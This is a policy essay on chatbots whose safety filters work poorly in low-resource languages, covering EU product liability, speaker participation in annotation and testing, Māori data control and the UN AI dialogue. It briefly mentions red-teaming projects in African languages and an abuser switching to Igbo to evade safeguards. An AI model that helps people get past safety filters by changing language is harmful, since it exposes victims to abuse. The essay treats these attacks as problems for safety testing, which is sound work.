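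The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may help some people who suffer physical harm. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the previous rules. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

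Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the company presents the product, how people can be expected to use it, and the needs of its intended users. If a developer advertises a chatbot in Igbo, Igbo speakers have a stronger case that it should be safe in their language. A published miss rate might lower their expectations, but the directive's preamble states that warnings alone don't make a defective product safe. Manufacturers can normally escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer that measured the gap before release can't use this defence.

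Companies can't use a contract to exclude this liability towards an injured person, although they may divide the cost among themselves. The maker of a defective guard model can be liable along with the maker of the chatbot that contains it. A local company that substantially modifies a system outside the original manufacturer's control can itself count as the manufacturer, so it could increase its own liability by retraining a model for a neglected language.

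The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Discrimination or purely financial loss alone is not enough for a claim, so a speaker whose harmless questions the guard keeps blocking could not claim for that, nor could a creator like Busolo for losing an account. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a clinic could not recover the cost of a nurse to check answers. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

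It is unclear whether the EU's new product liability directive covers a chatbot's bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that inaccurate advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. An Austrian paper had recommended applying grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The new directive's preamble also states that information is not a product. A developer could compare a chatbot's answer to the newspaper column. The injured person could reply that the defect is in the software, which should have blocked the answer.

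Which law applies also depends on where the injury happens. A Dholuo speaker injured in Berlin could try to claim under the directive, while one injured in Kisumu would normally have to rely on Kenyan law, even if the same system gave both the same answer.

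## Whose speakers are consulted, and with what power

Lawsuits come after the harm, and before a release speakers have a say only if the developer or a regulator gives them one. They may write or label examples as annotators, look for failures as testers, or advise the developer on whether to launch in their language. If they have a veto, they can prevent the launch. A developer that cites their involvement in its defence should claim no more than their role supports.

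| Role | What speakers decide | What this can justify | What it can't justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Which label fits a message | Saying that the labels match local usage | Saying that speakers accept the remaining risk |
| Tester | Which failures to look for | Saying how well the safeguard works for them | Saying that the result is good enough |
| Adviser on the launch | What to recommend | Saying that the developer heard objections first | Saying that speakers agreed |
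| Holder of a veto | Whether the launch goes ahead | Saying that the group's representatives approved it | Saying that everyone at risk consented |

Suppose, in the invented example, that a developer pays 20 speakers of the badly translated language to label messages. Their labels may bring the miss rate down from 39%, but someone who labels a message as a threat has not given an opinion on whether to release a chatbot that misses threats. The annotators may not know which product the labels are for.

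Testers who speak the local language can find failures that an English-speaking team would overlook. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example at an event recorded in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A system that first translates the phrase into English would then mistake a medical emergency for a remark about housework. A tester who reports this error improves the product, but the developer still decides whether to delay the release until it is fixed.

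### Annotation and testing

Proposals to give speakers a role often limit that role to annotation. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* calls for local communities to define and reduce harm, but in practice its "participatory alignment" means that annotators judge a model's responses in their own cultural context and developers train the model on those judgements. Earlier work by the same group found that such training substantially reduced culturally harmful responses without making answers less useful. The annotators therefore influenced how the model behaves, but not decisions about where to release it.

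Testing projects give speakers more freedom. For UbuntuGuard, a safety test for African languages, 155 experts in six countries wrote the hostile queries themselves, according to *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* (Olofsson, 2026). In March 2026 the GSMA, which represents mobile network operators, and Zindi, a platform for data science competitions, invited data scientists to attack models in underrepresented African languages and mixed-language text. The results are meant to become a reusable safety test. Olofsson sees the participants as writing the standard, but a test doesn't bind developers until somebody sets a pass mark and requires them to meet it.

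Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, let participants shape the research. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) describes its early work. People without formal training in the field could join, train a translation model for their own language with shared code, judge its output and become co-authors. They produced benchmarks for more than 30 African languages, with human evaluations for about a third. The participants chose the languages, but they didn't own much of the training text, which came from translated publications of the Jehovah's Witnesses. Religious prose also contains little of the slang that a safeguard has to recognize.

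Masakhane now has more than 2,000 members, and one of the principles Olofsson lists for it is that communities should own the data that represents them and decide how others use it. But Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, said at the event with Sibande that the hub works on 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. Speakers of the other languages may not have even the influence that an annotator has.

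The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI launched in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Its founders are research and civil society organizations, including Digital Futures Lab in India and ITS Rio in Brazil. They announced five projects: multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms, guidance for public procurement, evaluation methods, and a study of health information systems. In May, Digital Futures Lab wrote in *Issue #32* that a Global South AI Safety Report was also planned.

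Most of this work is testing. The procurement project could give speakers more power, because a government that adopts the guidance can refuse to buy a system that fails in a local language. But the network itself can't delay a launch, and its founders may need the cooperation of the companies they evaluate. One founder, the Global Center on AI Governance, lists Meta and Google among its research partners. Such ties can give testers access to data and staff, but they also give them a reason to soften their criticism.

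Microsoft's Natasha Crampton told the launch audience that the hard part is extending community-led evaluation to thousands of languages and cultural settings and keeping it going. Continuous testing would be expensive, but asking speakers whether to launch is much cheaper, so cost doesn't explain why a company would ask them for labels but not for their opinion on launching.

### Māori control of speech data

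Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, has gone furthest towards giving speakers control. In 2018 it asked people to record themselves reading Māori sentences, and within ten days about 2,500 people had recorded some 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition system, which can help transcribe its archive of older native speakers. It declined to hand the data to large technology companies and wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which requires anyone who wants to use the data to get permission and to use it in ways that benefit Māori.

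Te Hiku therefore has a veto over its recordings and its own products, but not over other companies' products. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model whose training data, collected from the internet, included more than 1,000 hours labelled as Māori. Te Hiku's staff objected in *OpenAI's Whisper Is Another Case Study in Colonisation* (2023), but they could not withdraw the model. A group that controls a dataset can prevent a launch only if the developer has no other source of data. A pivot-based safeguard depends even less on such a dataset, since it can use any translator that already covers the language.

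Communities with smaller archives are in a weaker position. Kanjilal, of India's Digital Empowerment Foundation, reports that civil society groups and public-interest media often hold oral histories and recordings that AI developers could use, but struggle to judge what these are worth. A group that doesn't know the value of its archive may sell it for too little or agree to terms that give it no say over later products.

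### Advice before a launch

Meta interviewed 44 speakers of low-resource languages about their needs and their views of translation technology while developing the translation model in *No Language Left Behind*. Many were immigrants in the United States and Europe, and 17 worked in technology. The interviews helped Meta decide what to build, but Meta did not consult the speakers about the release or give them any power over it.

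Masakhane's volunteers, UbuntuGuard's experts and Meta's interviewees contributed labels, tests or opinions, and Te Hiku controlled only what it owned. None of them decided whether an outside company could offer a chatbot with a weak safeguard in their language. In the documented cases, then, speakers mostly did annotation and testing. Companies may also consult speakers privately before a launch, but if they don't publish the consultation, outsiders can't tell whether they listened.

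### What the UN Dialogue decided

Governments could require such consultation, and could have discussed it at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 163 countries sent delegations. Before the meeting, Schlaepfer urged them to treat weak performance in low-resource languages as a safety problem as well as an inequity. CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger focus on linguistic diversity* reports that civil society groups asked for shared collections of multilingual evaluation tools and more involvement of local language experts.

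Language was on the Dialogue's agenda, and a UN transcript shows that Rashid Khan, co-founder of the chatbot company Yellow.ai and co-chair of one session, asked how AI could reflect low-resource and Indigenous languages. But the Dialogue exists to exchange practices and foster common approaches, not to adopt binding rules. Its outcome was an 18-page summary by its two co-chairs, published on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

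The co-chairs identified four areas of emerging agreement. The text the UN has published on these areas mentions language only through the word "linguistic" in a list of AI's implications. It contains no request for developers to test safeguards in each language or to consult speakers before a launch. The most closely related point is a call to build countries' capacity as well as their access to AI.

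Delegations agreed more readily on access to AI than on human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares their written statements and finds that the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly referred to human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The recurring theme was universal access to the technology. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* objects to the assumption that more access is always desirable. A delegation that assumes this is likely to see a delayed launch in a language as a loss, even if speakers of that language asked for the delay.

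In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions write that women and Indigenous Peoples were insufficiently represented at the session and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly. They ask the organizers to help people from the Global South get visas. The next session is in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings, so a requirement to consult speakers of the affected languages could still reach the agenda.

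### Whether speakers want the technology

People who demand more participation assume that speakers want a chatbot and a safeguard in their language. Steven Bird, a computer scientist and linguist who works with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia, questions this. In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020), he argues that technologists treat Indigenous languages as data they are free to take. When they turn local knowledge into a commodity, they push aside the people who hold authority over it. He says this repeats one of the causes of language loss, even if they say they are saving the language.

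His *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and Other High-Resource Scenarios* (2022) adds that small languages differ from large ones in how they are used, not only in how much data they have. Many people speak a local language at home and on their land, and a more widely shared one with outsiders. They may prefer to deal with a clinic, a bank or a chatbot in the shared language. If so, a developer that spends three years on a safeguard for the local language may do more to lengthen its list of supported languages than to help the speakers.

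People who build tools for their own communities give a different account. The Reuters Institute's *These pioneers are working to keep their countries' languages alive* draws on interviews with six journalists and experts. Sebastián Auyanet leads a project at El Surti, a Paraguayan news site, to make chatbots understand spoken Guaraní. He says the site's reporting currently excludes people who speak only Guaraní. Jaemark Tordecilla, a media adviser in the Philippines, describes five-person newsrooms that desperately need transcription tools but work in regional languages the tools don't support.

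Auyanet's and Bird's positions conflict less than they seem to. Guaraní has almost 12 million speakers and is an official language of Paraguay, while Bird writes mainly about much smaller communities. Auyanet also wants the system to recognize questions in Guaraní and answer them in Spanish, which fits Bird's account of two languages used for different purposes. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages, and similarly found that they were more interested in tools that understand their dialect than in tools that produce it.

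Community builders don't always choose native technology either. Akili, a fact-checking app from the West African news outlet Tama Media, is meant to answer spoken questions in local languages. Its team has experimented with Google Translate and with building its own translator. An outsider who opposed every pivot through translation on behalf of West African speakers would be opposing some of the people who build tools for them, though those builders can't speak for everyone who shares their language.

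### Who speaks for a language

A panel of speakers can easily leave out a dialect. If 10% of speakers use a dialect that the translator handles badly, and the developer picks 12 speakers at random, there is about a 28% chance (0.9¹²) that none of them speaks it and about a 66% chance that at most one does. A miss rate of 39% for the whole language could be the weighted average of 34% in the other dialects and 84% in this one. The developer should therefore reserve places for speakers of the dialects with the worst results, which it can identify only by testing each dialect separately.

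People in the diaspora are easier to reach, often speak English and can criticize their home government more safely. Meta's interviewees included many such people. But someone in London who has a doctor and can use the English safeguard bears little of the risk that a villager with neither would face. Diaspora speakers are well placed to explain slang and political insults, but less so to accept a risk on behalf of people at home.

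A government may be the worst choice to represent a language's speakers. Daria Minsky, a Belarusian media specialist who works with newsrooms in exile, told the Reuters Institute that models tend to repeat official narratives because authoritarian governments produce much of the available text. When she compared models, ChatGPT spelled the nationality "Belarusian", as the democratic opposition does, and DeepSeek spelled it "Belorussian", which she associates with the regime. A developer that let such a government define harmful content could end up with a safeguard that blocks the opposition.

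A hostile state might also welcome a safeguard that works well, because a translator and classifier that can find threats in a minority language can find dissent in it too. Some speakers may therefore be safer if AI systems handle their language poorly. They would need a way to tell the developer this without their government's knowledge, which a public hearing would not provide.

### Consent and the people harmed

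Even a well-chosen panel of speakers can't consent for everyone at risk. For example, a panel of Igbo speakers doesn't represent an English-speaking victim whose abuser switched to Igbo to get around the safeguards.

A speakers' panel can give authorization, much as a town council does when it approves a chemical plant. Residents who opposed the plant still have to live beside it, but they could vote in the council election, they can vote the councillors out, and they may be able to claim compensation after an accident. A speakers' panel lacks these features unless somebody builds them in, and without them its approval is closer to a recommendation by a few informed people.

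For some decisions, the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) sets the higher standard of free, prior and informed consent. The community must be able to refuse without pressure, decide before the project starts, and know what it involves. For a launch, the community would have to know the miss rate and the over-blocking rate in its own language, so a developer that hasn't measured them can't obtain such consent. The declaration is addressed mainly to states, isn't binding as a treaty would be, and covers only Indigenous peoples, so most speakers of Hausa or Lao could not rely on it. Even Indigenous peoples are often not asked. At a UN session on Indigenous peoples and AI, a speaker said the main concerns included the use of Indigenous peoples' data without this consent and their exclusion from decisions.

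### Consultation without the power to delay

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the policy analyst Sherry Arnstein classed consultation as a form of tokenism because it does not assure people that their views will count. A developer that has already announced its launch date can hold a hearing, thank the speakers and proceed as planned. It can then say that it consulted the community, which makes the launch harder to criticize than if it had asked nobody.

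Olofsson therefore wants communities to have authority over how developers collect, use and share language data, not just a chance to comment. She also argues that no major jurisdiction has a rule that would stop a high-risk system from launching if it works reliably in one language but not in another. That is slightly too strong, since the American requirement for human review of critical medical translations limits some such uses, although it doesn't give patients a vote.

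Voluntary promises are not enough. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, AI companies committed to sharing usage data and developing multilingual benchmarks. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* warns that these commitments could become a box-checking exercise. At the launch of the Global South network, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said, "there is no penalty of not being safe".

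Consultation can be useful even without a veto. Speakers might tell a developer that its planned warning makes no sense in Tigrinya, and the developer might fix it. A veto can also do harm if it lets a dozen people keep homework help from millions who want it. Whoever controls the panel that holds the veto would control the product, which gives a hostile state a reason to take over the panel.

A limited power to delay would avoid much of this. For example, the panel could postpone medical advice or companion characters in its language for six months, or until the safeguard passes an outside body's test, but it could not block homework help. The developer would publish the panel's advice before the launch and answer each objection. It would pay the members regardless of what they recommended, and others would help choose them. The panel still couldn't consent for third parties, but the developer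 would have to consult it while its advice could still change the plan.

### How the four responses look to speakers

Elswah surveyed Kenyans and Tanzanians about content moderation. Popken and Raman asked professionals how they use language models, the Reuters Institute asked journalists which tools they lack, and Blaschke and colleagues asked dialect speakers which tools they would like. None asked whether a company should release a chatbot whose safeguard works badly in the respondents' language. Any ranking of the four responses by what speakers prefer is therefore a guess, and so is a developer's claim that speakers would rather have a flawed product than none.

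The interviews offer some hints. Tordecilla's five-person newsrooms would probably favour immediate release, but they want transcription, which a reporter can check against the recording. A patient can't check medical advice that way. Auyanet's complaint about exclusion suggests that withholding Guaraní would be unpopular with the people his project is meant to reach. The five civil society coalitions, by contrast, want mandatory performance thresholds for demographic groups before anyone uses AI in clinics, courts or social protection. Applied to languages, that would amount to restricting risky features. Their demands for more transparency, and for data that underrepresented communities have agreed to share, also support publishing reliability and building native safeguards. All these people are journalists or advocates, though, and may not think like most speakers.

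A useful survey would give respondents real figures, such as a safeguard missing 390 of 1,000 harmful messages and blocking 23% of harmless ones, and explain what the chatbot itself would refuse. It would ask about homework, medical advice and companion characters separately, and let people choose release, refusal or a delay of a stated length. It would include people who don't use AI, because they can be targets too. Interviewers would have to ask the questions aloud in respondents' own language, since an online form in English would mostly reach people who already have the better safeguard.
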